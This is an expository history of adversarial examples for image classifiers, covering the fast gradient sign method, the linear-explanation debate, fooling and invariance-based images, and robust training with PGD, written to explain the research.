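An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels and discards any finer difference. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not treat two images differently if every pixel agrees to within that precision. They therefore limited the L-infinity size of a perturbation, which allows all pixels to change at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

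Suppose a classifier computes a linear score $w\cdot x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\eta$. To raise the score as much as possible, one adds $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one. This gives

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon mn,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The permitted change per pixel stays the same as $n$ grows, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

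For a digit image with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the shift is $784\times0.05\times0.1=3.92$, although each pixel contributes only 0.005. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{784}\times0.005=0.14$. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount and have an L2 length of 2.8, but the first has $\sqrt{784}=28$ times the effect of the second.

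Suppose an image has a score of 1 and the classifier changes its answer at 0. A random pattern of this size has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of lowering the score to 0. The aligned pattern does so with a change of only 0.026 per pixel. Noise tests had been so reassuring because they measured the typical effect of a perturbation, which in many dimensions is far smaller than the worst effect.

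Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this relationship holds beyond the simple example. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, a perturbation in a random direction usually has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary. They extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can combine $m$ random patterns in any proportions but cannot choose the patterns. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum length, or about ten times the minimum if $m$ is 1% of $d$.

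Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on networks for digits, small colour photographs and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For attackers who controlled between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average distance was within 10% of the predicted value. For the ImageNet networks, $\sqrt d$ is about 400, so completely random noise would have to be roughly 400 times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

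### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss is approximately so. If $J(x,y)$ is the loss at image $x$ with correct label $y$, the first-order expansion is

$$J(x+\eta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\eta\cdot\nabla_x J(x,y).$$

Only the last term depends on the perturbation. It is a sum with one term per pixel, so one can maximise each term separately, exactly as in the linear case. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

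$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr).$$

For a three-pixel image with slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the method would add 0.1 to the first and third pixels and subtract 0.1 from the second. The predicted rise in the loss is $0.1\times(2+0.5+0.1)=0.26$. Back-propagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many.

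The prediction is accurate only if the slopes stay much the same between $x$ and $x+\eta$. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because designers had made networks nearly linear to make them easier to train. The popular rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero, is made of two straight pieces. A maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is also made of straight pieces. Even with S-shaped units, practitioners took care to keep most activity in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

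The method worked on every model reported. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on the MNIST test set, softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The preprocessed pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

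The best-known illustration used GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet. The network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a perturbation with $\varepsilon=0.007$, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. This change corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the two photographs look identical.

The digit perturbations were much larger. A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey steps, and its L2 length over a whole digit can reach 7, more than four times the 1.62 that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their small network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this size was acceptable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or background, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The error rates therefore show that the networks failed on legible digits, but the only evidence here for failure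 under imperceptible changes is one image, the panda.

### Long stretches of errors

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets. If so, a network's answer should flip back and forth as an image moves in a straight line. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on an image of a 4. They moved it forwards and backwards along the direction given by their method and recorded a maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network gave the right answer only in a narrow range around the original image, and beyond that the wrong answers persisted over long distances.

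They showed this for a single image, but other work supports the conclusion. Fawzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Tabacof and Valle, who found that adversarial examples occupy dense regions of pixel space and are not isolated points. A nearly flat boundary close to an image would produce such regions, because the network misclassifies every point on the far side. Ordinary tests would miss even a very large region, because natural images do not contain the pattern needed to reach it.

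Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", the hiding of one message inside another. A linear classifier responds to whatever part of an image matches its weights, even when the visible picture is a much stronger signal.

Broad regions of error also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Another network whose decision boundary has roughly the same orientation will usually misclassify the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, networks that misclassify the same image should give it the same wrong label.

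Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear explanation by giving adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network to two simpler classifiers: softmax regression, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is built from Gaussian units. When the maxout network and the simpler classifier both got an image wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Picking a wrong digit at random would match about 11% of the time. The higher rate for softmax regression favours a linear cause, but some of the agreement may reflect which digits look alike. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounted for a significant share of the mistakes that transferred.

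### Noise, averaging and other remedies

They also tried several remedies that should have worked if the cause were something other than linearity. The table gives each model's error rate on MNIST digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon=0.25$, with the alterations computed for that model.

| Model | Error on altered digits | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
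| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Training with random noise made almost no difference because, as in the 784-pixel example, random changes mostly cancel out. The training therefore rarely includes a harmful change, and in many cases the noise even lowers the loss.

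The ensemble was a test of whether averaging networks would remove their individual quirks. Its twelve networks started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders, but their average was no harder to fool than a single network. Even when the attack targeted only one of the twelve, the ensemble misclassified 87.9% of the digits.

The generative model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary test digits but nearly all of the altered ones. It had learned what digits look like as well as how to label them, which might have been expected to help it detect that an altered digit was unusual. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that another kind of generative training might still help.

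Only the RBF network had low confidence in its mistakes. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, so it was not locally stable, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A user could at least have recognised its answers as unreliable. Its confidence was low because its units respond only near their centres, which is also why networks of Gaussian units had rejected random shapes in earlier experiments.

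Such units generalise poorly, however, because ordinary variation between images of the same thing changes their output too much. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks from these and similar non-linear units, but every version non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data. They concluded that making networks easy to train conflicts with making them resist perturbation, though better optimisation methods might one day remove this conflict.

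### The first practical adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on adversarial examples, but each example required a slow search. With the fast gradient sign method, a program could make new ones at every step of training, always aimed at the network's current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on the altered one:

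$$\tilde J(x,y)=\tfrac12 J(x,y)+\tfrac12 J\bigl(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\,y\bigr).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, one can work out the loss on the altered image exactly. The usual logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right and $b$ is a constant that the classifier learns. The worst perturbation lowers $z$ by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the loss becomes

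$$\log\Bigl(1+e^{-\left(z-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\right)}\Bigr).$$

With the weights of the earlier example, training on altered images therefore subtracts 3.92 from every $z$. An image with $z=2$ now counts as a mistake, while one with $z=20$ still has a negligible loss, so the penalty on the weights disappears once the classifier is confident enough. L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on the same sum $\sum_i|w_i|$, remains however confident the classifier is. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%, and smaller values brought no benefit.

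Adversarial training worked much better, lowering a maxout network's error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on altered validation images to decide when to stop training. Over five runs, the average test error was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. The 0.782% was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

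The error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network, so the improvement extended beyond examples computed from its own slopes. But when it misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Unlike the 2013 experiment, this one measured stability as well as test accuracy, and both improved. But it measured stability only against the one-step method used in training. That method relies on the slopes at the original image, so a network could learn to make those slopes misleading without becoming stable throughout the surrounding region. Later researchers therefore trained networks on the worst perturbations a longer search could find.

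The result also limits the scope of the linear explanation. A linear classifier cannot be flat around each training image and also give different answers to different images, but a network with a hidden layer can. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore did not regard instability as unavoidable in deep networks. Standard training does not optimise for stability, and the units that make training easy also make steep, nearly linear functions easy to learn.

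### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin made the most detailed objection, arguing that the number of dimensions supports the linear explanation less than it seems to. The shift $\varepsilon mn$ grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score $w\cdot x$ if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The perturbation then has the same effect relative to the score however large the image is.

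They trained one linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s in images of the usual 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which are RMS changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel. So multiplying the number of dimensions by 51 made the classifier barely any easier to fool.

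Whether the objection holds depends on how well the weights match the image. Enlarging a digit mostly repeats existing pixels, so the score and the perturbation's effect both grow 51-fold. But suppose each pixel is +1 or −1, with a sign unrelated to that of its weight, and every weight has size 0.05. The terms of $w\cdot x$ then mostly cancel, and the typical score is 1.4 with 784 pixels and 10 with 40,000. The change per pixel needed to bring the score to zero falls from 0.036 to 0.005. Dimension matters a great deal in this case, because the score grows only as the square root of the number of pixels, while the effect of a fixed change per pixel grows in proportion to that number.

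Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is either all black or all white. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. An image reaches the classifier's boundary only when its whole right half is turned mid-grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, although it can still make them possible.

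Their alternative relies on the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images hardly vary with almost no effect on how it classifies them. Suppose the images have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.001 along another, and measure the boundary's tilt from the position perpendicular to the first axis, where it uses only the first coordinate. Increasing the tilt towards the second axis from 9 degrees to 81 changes the class of only 0.2% of the images, but it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. The shortest way to cross the boundary is then a change that real images almost never show and that looks like meaningless noise to a person.

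This could explain a difference that the linear explanation does not. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are easy to see and roughly resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like random noise. Tanay and Griffin produced noise-like perturbations with a linear classifier too, by regularising it so little that its boundary tilted to fit individual training images. They suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks might also result from overfitting, which suitable regularisation could correct.

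Their own results cast some doubt on that suggestion. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the test error was only 1.2%. But rescaling gave extra weight to pixels that rarely vary, which tilted the boundary more than in any classifier trained on the original images, so the classifier was extremely unstable even though it generalised well. Overfitting is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of 2013, where adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Tilting along directions in which the whole data set varies little is consistent with this transfer, because both halves share those directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this kind of tilt.

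### Testing whether networks are nearly linear

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the premise of the linear explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network built from rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and they found a way to locate every point where a straight line passes from one region to the next. If the linear explanation held in its strictest form, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region.

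Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear regions between the original image and the adversarial one. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the line to the adversarial image crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The regions might still have had almost the same slopes, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation was false.

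This rules out the strict version, but the attack works as long as the loss rises overall in the one direction it takes, even if the gradient changes a great deal in other respects. The findings also do not contradict Fawzi and colleagues' evidence of flat boundaries, because a network's scores can change unevenly on the way to a nearly flat boundary.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in input space, which suggests that they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation, because Goodfellow and colleagues had expected resistance to require more non-linearity. But a linear score can also be stable if its slopes are small relative to its margin. Near-linearity therefore explains why a single gradient step finds adversarial examples so easily,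 but not how small the perturbations can be.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise suggests that linearity alone may not explain the loss of accuracy under attack. In its experiments, linearity had a stronger effect when combined with the usual requirement that a network's output probabilities add up to one. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no explanation that all researchers accepted.

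Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri later proved a version of the linear explanation for untrained networks, whose weights are random, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). If the number of layers is fixed and no layer is too narrow, a small step along the gradient very probably reverses the sign of the output. Relative to the input, the length of this step shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs. The step works because such a network is very close to linear around any given input, and its output is small compared with its slope, as in the example with unrelated signs. But if the number of layers grows quickly enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes almost the same output everywhere and has no adversarial examples.

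Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed many more kinds of unit. They also needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, which is all the attack requires, rather than in every direction around the input.

These theorems show that instability can exist before a network has learned anything, so it need not come from overfitting. They do not show that training preserves it, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a result for trained networks with one hidden layer, but it applies only to training sets no larger than about the square root of the number of network inputs, or about 28 images for MNIST digits.

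## Unrecognisable images and what the results of 2013 and 2014 refuted

The adversarial examples of 2013 began as real images that a network had classified correctly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune instead produced images that people could not recognise, but that accurate networks assigned to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. They called these fooling images. In 1989, Linden and Kindermann had described confident answers to meaningless inputs, but in much smaller networks.

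Fooling images challenge the belief that a network is confident only when its input resembles the class it chooses. They do not show that a network is unstable near the images it classifies correctly, because they are usually far from every real image.

### Evolving images for a network

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They used two trained networks with fixed weights. One was a version of AlexNet with an error rate of 42.6% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the other was LeNet, a convolutional network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits. They then searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the best image so far for every class. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the altered image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces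 that image.

They stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding holds a separate number for each grey or colour value, and these numbers start as random noise and change independently. The indirect encoding holds a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Such a network tends to produce regular patterns, such as repeated bands from a sine function of the vertical coordinate or left-right symmetry from a Gaussian function of the horizontal one. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures by selecting the ones they liked, and both people and AlexNet could often recognise the results.

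On digits, both encodings produced images that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence. The directly encoded images looked like television static and took fewer than 50 generations to evolve. The indirectly encoded ones had more structure. Those that LeNet classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, and 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. With the indirect encoding, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. Confidence therefore helped separate correct from incorrect classifications of real photographs, but it did not distinguish a correctly classified photograph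 from a synthetic pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues also produced such images without an evolutionary algorithm. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and followed the gradient that raised the network's confidence in a chosen class, which is a form of network inversion. The confidence reached 99.99%, and the images were still mostly unrecognisable. Blurring the image slightly at each step made it easier to recognise but lowered the confidence a little.

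Many of the evolved patterns contained features typical of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Patterns often repeated one element many times, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects. The experiment shows more directly that parts can be enough for a confident answer. The search selected images only for confidence, so once the parts were enough, there was no pressure to form a whole object.

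Images evolved to fool one network could also fool another. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved for one of them, but only 6.1% of the images scored above 99% for the same class on both. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, whereas picking one of the 1,000 classes at random would succeed 0.1% of the time.

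### Confidence far from the data

Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis was that these networks only learn to discriminate between classes. Such a network estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image, and never estimates $p(x)$, how likely the image itself is. The last layer usually converts the class scores $a_1,\dots,a_C$ into probabilities with the softmax formula

$$p_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

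These probabilities add up to one, so they show only how far one class is ahead of the others. If one of ten classes has a score 2 higher than each of the others, its probability is 45%. In a linear classifier without constant terms, multiplying every input value by 5 raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.96%, although the input looks no more like a member of the class.

The formula may also explain why AlexNet gave lower confidence to the images evolved for dogs and cats. ImageNet has classes for many breeds of each, and a pattern that matches three breeds equally cannot score above a third for any of them. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that the larger number of dog and cat photographs had made the network harder to fool on those classes.

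Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such images were much easier to find than the evolutionary search suggested. They gave several classifiers 10,000 samples of pure Gaussian noise (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned a probability above 0.5 to any class.

| Classifier | Data it had learned from | Error on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
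| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, independent outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Independent outputs let a network give every class a low probability, which reduced confident errors on unrecognisable images but did not eliminate them. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to linearity, as they had with adversarial examples. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, while the outputs of an RBF network's Gaussian units fall towards zero.

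Goodfellow and colleagues' test was easier than Nguyen and colleagues' because it counted any class. Of the softmax maxout network's errors on noise, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. To produce a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step to the noise, in the direction that favoured that class. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. Aeroplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%, or about four attempts per image. They called the evolutionary search overkill, though they allowed that ImageNet might need it. But gradient ascent had reached 99.99% confidence on Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet network too, so the direct encoding probably did poorly there more because the search was weak than because the network was hard to fool.

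Both groups tried training on unrecognisable inputs. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images, retrained the digit network, evolved new images against it and repeated this until they had a fifteenth network. Images evolved against that network still fooled it with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the encoding. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but noise with one gradient step added still fooled it. Vasconcelos's 1995 objection, that negative training does not guarantee a closed boundary around the genuine digits, still applied.

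### Different objects with identical outputs

If a meaningless pattern can receive the same scores as a photograph, one may ask how much of a photograph can change without affecting the scores at all. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that almost everything can. They defined an invariance-based adversarial example as an input $x^*$ for which

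$$F(x^*)=F(x)\quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*)\neq o(x),$$

where $F$ gives the class scores and $o$ is the correct answer, for instance a person's. The network is too sensitive in the examples of 2013 and not sensitive enough in these.

Some information is inevitably lost, because 1,000 scores cannot record every difference between images with 150,000 colour values. Jacobsen and colleagues wanted to know whether the lost information included what people use to recognise the object. They built a network that they could run exactly backwards. It has as many outputs as inputs, but uses only a few outputs as class scores and ignores the rest when classifying. They took the scores from image A and the ignored outputs from image B, then ran the network backwards to find the image that produces this combination.

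The same procedure works on a network whose input has only two pixels. Suppose its score is the sum of the pixels, and the output it ignores is the left pixel minus the right. Image A, with pixels of 0.9 and 0.1, has a score of 1 and a difference of 0.8. Image B, with pixels of 0.2 and 0.6, has a difference of −0.4. Combining A's score with B's difference gives an image with pixels of 0.3 and 0.7. This image is brighter on the right, like B, but the classifier cannot distinguish it from A.

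On MNIST and ImageNet, the combined images looked like B, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as A. The ImageNet network had a 29.5% error rate, similar to that of common designs, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. An approximate, gradient-based version of the attack also worked on ResNet152, a widely used network that is not reversible.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the class but not for using all of it. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that revealed the class. An ordinary network made no errors while the pixel was present and misclassified 73.8% of the digits without it. Removing the pixel changes the image by an L2 distance of at most 1, less than the 1.62 that Szegedy and colleagues needed for their small digit network. The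 network was too sensitive to the pixel because it had learned to ignore the digit.

They also devised a loss that penalises the network if another classifier can work out the class from the ignored outputs. With this loss, exchanging the ignored outputs changed a digit's style but not its identity. In the test with the extra pixel, the reversible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still poor for MNIST.

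### Early reactions

The popular coverage went beyond the evidence. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014) raised the possibility of deep flaws in all neural networks, "including possibly a human brain", though the 2013 experiments had tested only a handful of networks and no people. Lipton replied in *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, pointing out that many of the problems are common to most of machine learning. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow listed as misconceptions the ideas that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods, that adversarial examples do not occur in practice, and that they are easy to solve.

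Neocleous and Schizas (2014), in *On the Claim for the Existence of “Adversarial Examples” in Deep Learning*, argued that nobody had universally proven that adversarial examples exist, and suggested that one could develop networks that classify them correctly. Experiments on a few networks are enough to establish that adversarial examples exist, though they cannot show that every possible network fails. Szegedy and colleagues had found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

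Cosma Shalizi was less surprised than most. He reasoned that training takes no account of continuity at small scales, and concluded in the November 2014 slides in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* that "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do". This explains why training does not rule out adversarial examples, but not why it produces them so close to nearly every image. Gaussian kernel machines are trained on images with the same gaps between them, but their formula can keep their output smooth across those gaps.

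Shalizi also wondered whether adding fresh noise to every image each time the network used it would help. A month later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that training a maxout network with noise left it about as easy to fool as before. In comments added after reading Nguyen and colleagues' paper, Shalizi noted that a network's answer can change when people see no difference in an image, and can stay the same when they see an enormous one. He concluded that people and networks group images in entirely different ways. Fooling images are weaker evidence than he suggested that a network's answer can survive enormous changes, because the evolutionary search did not begin with a real member of the class and alter it. Jacobsen and colleagues did start with a real image, and replaced its content while keeping the network's scores the same.

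Goodfellow and colleagues judged what networks had learned more harshly. They compared an accurate classifier to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks convincing only from the expected viewpoint. They wrote that the classifier works on naturally occurring data, but that rare inputs reveal it has not learned the concepts behind the labels. They and Shalizi agreed on the facts and treated test accuracy as evidence only about inputs like those in the test. Yoshua Bengio later recalled, in an article on Portside, that everyone knew these systems sometimes made stupid mistakes, but that the type of mistake surprised them.

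A decade later, Szegedy and colleagues' paper was runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award, behind Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (AIhub, *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners*, 2024). The award recognised the paper's lasting influence and does not settle which of its explanations were right.

### Which beliefs survived

The results did not refute target smoothness, because the experiments depended on it. Misclassifying an imperceptibly altered photograph of a car is an error only if the correct answer is still "car". However, the assumption has to be about changes that seem small to people, and a numerical limit on the perturbation may not ensure this. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found images altered within such limits whose correct class had changed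 while the network's answer had not. Classifiers trained to resist perturbations made this mistake more often than ordinary ones.

The results also did not refute Poggio and Girosi's argument that a learner needs some assumption beyond its data. If anything, they supported it, since networks could fit the training images, do well on the test images and still be wrong on inputs in between. People were wrong to suppose that the assumption built into deep networks, as trained in practice, was smoothness over short distances.

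The experiments of 2013 refuted the general rule that high test accuracy implies local stability by producing many counterexamples, though one would have been enough. The weaker claim that accurate networks usually tolerate modest random noise held up better. The results did not show that accuracy causes instability, and in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments adversarial training improved both accuracy and stability.

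Many computer vision researchers had also relied on the idea that the distance between two images in a network's features approximates how different they look to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this cannot hold in general if a network can represent two identical-looking images as belonging to completely different classes. Jacobsen and colleagues later showed the opposite error, in which a network gives identical class scores to images of different things. Feature distance may still be useful for comparing ordinary photographs, which rarely differ in the directions an attack selects, but it is not guaranteed to match human perception.

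The earliest results already showed that the problem was not limited to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues' table included three linear classifiers, and Biggio and colleagues had fooled support vector machines earlier in 2013. The post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* showed the same weakness in simple classifiers of photographs. It argued that deep networks get the flaw from their linear parts but might be fixable, because their designers can combine those parts into more resistant functions. Some models were still more vulnerable than others, as the RBF network's results showed.

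Szegedy and colleagues loosely described the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" in their paper's abstract. A function is continuous at a point if one can keep the change in its output below any chosen limit by making the change in its input small enough. Weighted sums and rectified linear units are continuous, and so is any chain of them, so the class scores are continuous too. Only the final label changes abruptly, which happens in any classifier that gives different answers to different images.

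The scores do not even have to be very steep. People could hardly see AlexNet's average perturbation, but it was long enough to change the top-scoring class at a moderate slope, even when that class was clearly ahead. Shalizi's slides on adversarial examples have a more accurate heading, "The Learned Classifier Isn't Perceptually Continuous".

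## Stability as a separate goal of learning, 2015 to 2026

After 2014, researchers began to measure stability directly instead of inferring it from test accuracy. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* treats generalisation and robustness as two properties of a learning algorithm, and each now has its own error rate. The two rates can differ greatly for the same network, and more data and longer training affect them differently.

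### Robust error

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define robust error in the same way as ordinary error, except that an adversary may first apply the most harmful perturbation within a stated limit. Both are averages over the data distribution $D$:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq y]\bigr],\qquad R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\Bigr].$$

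The maximum is 1 if any permitted perturbation $\delta$ causes a wrong answer, and 0 if none does. A perturbation of zero is always permitted, so robust error is never lower than ordinary error. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation.

Low robust error requires both accuracy and stability. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but 300 of those 950 have a misclassified neighbour within the limit. Its ordinary error is 5% and its robust error is 35%. The gap of 30 percentage points is the share of images it classifies correctly but not stably. A network that gives every image the same answer has no such gap, but its robust error is still 50% if there are two equally common classes.

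The formula uses the label of $x$ for all its neighbours, so it makes sense only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough for target smoothness to hold. It also requires finding the worst perturbation for each image. If researchers could do that exactly, Hoeffding's inequality would apply to robust error as it does to ordinary error, and 10,000 test images would again be plenty. In practice, they run an attack, and a stronger one might succeed where it fails, so the result is only a lower bound on the robust error on the test set.

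### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the worst case the aim of training. They sought the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is the training loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack.

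Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and two groups had already applied them to adversarial training in 2015, both using one-step attacks. One group, Uri Shaham and colleagues, reported 70% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.7 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that changing each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which would fool any classifier, so the attack used to measure the 70% must have missed perturbations that were easy to construct.

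Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\bigr).$$

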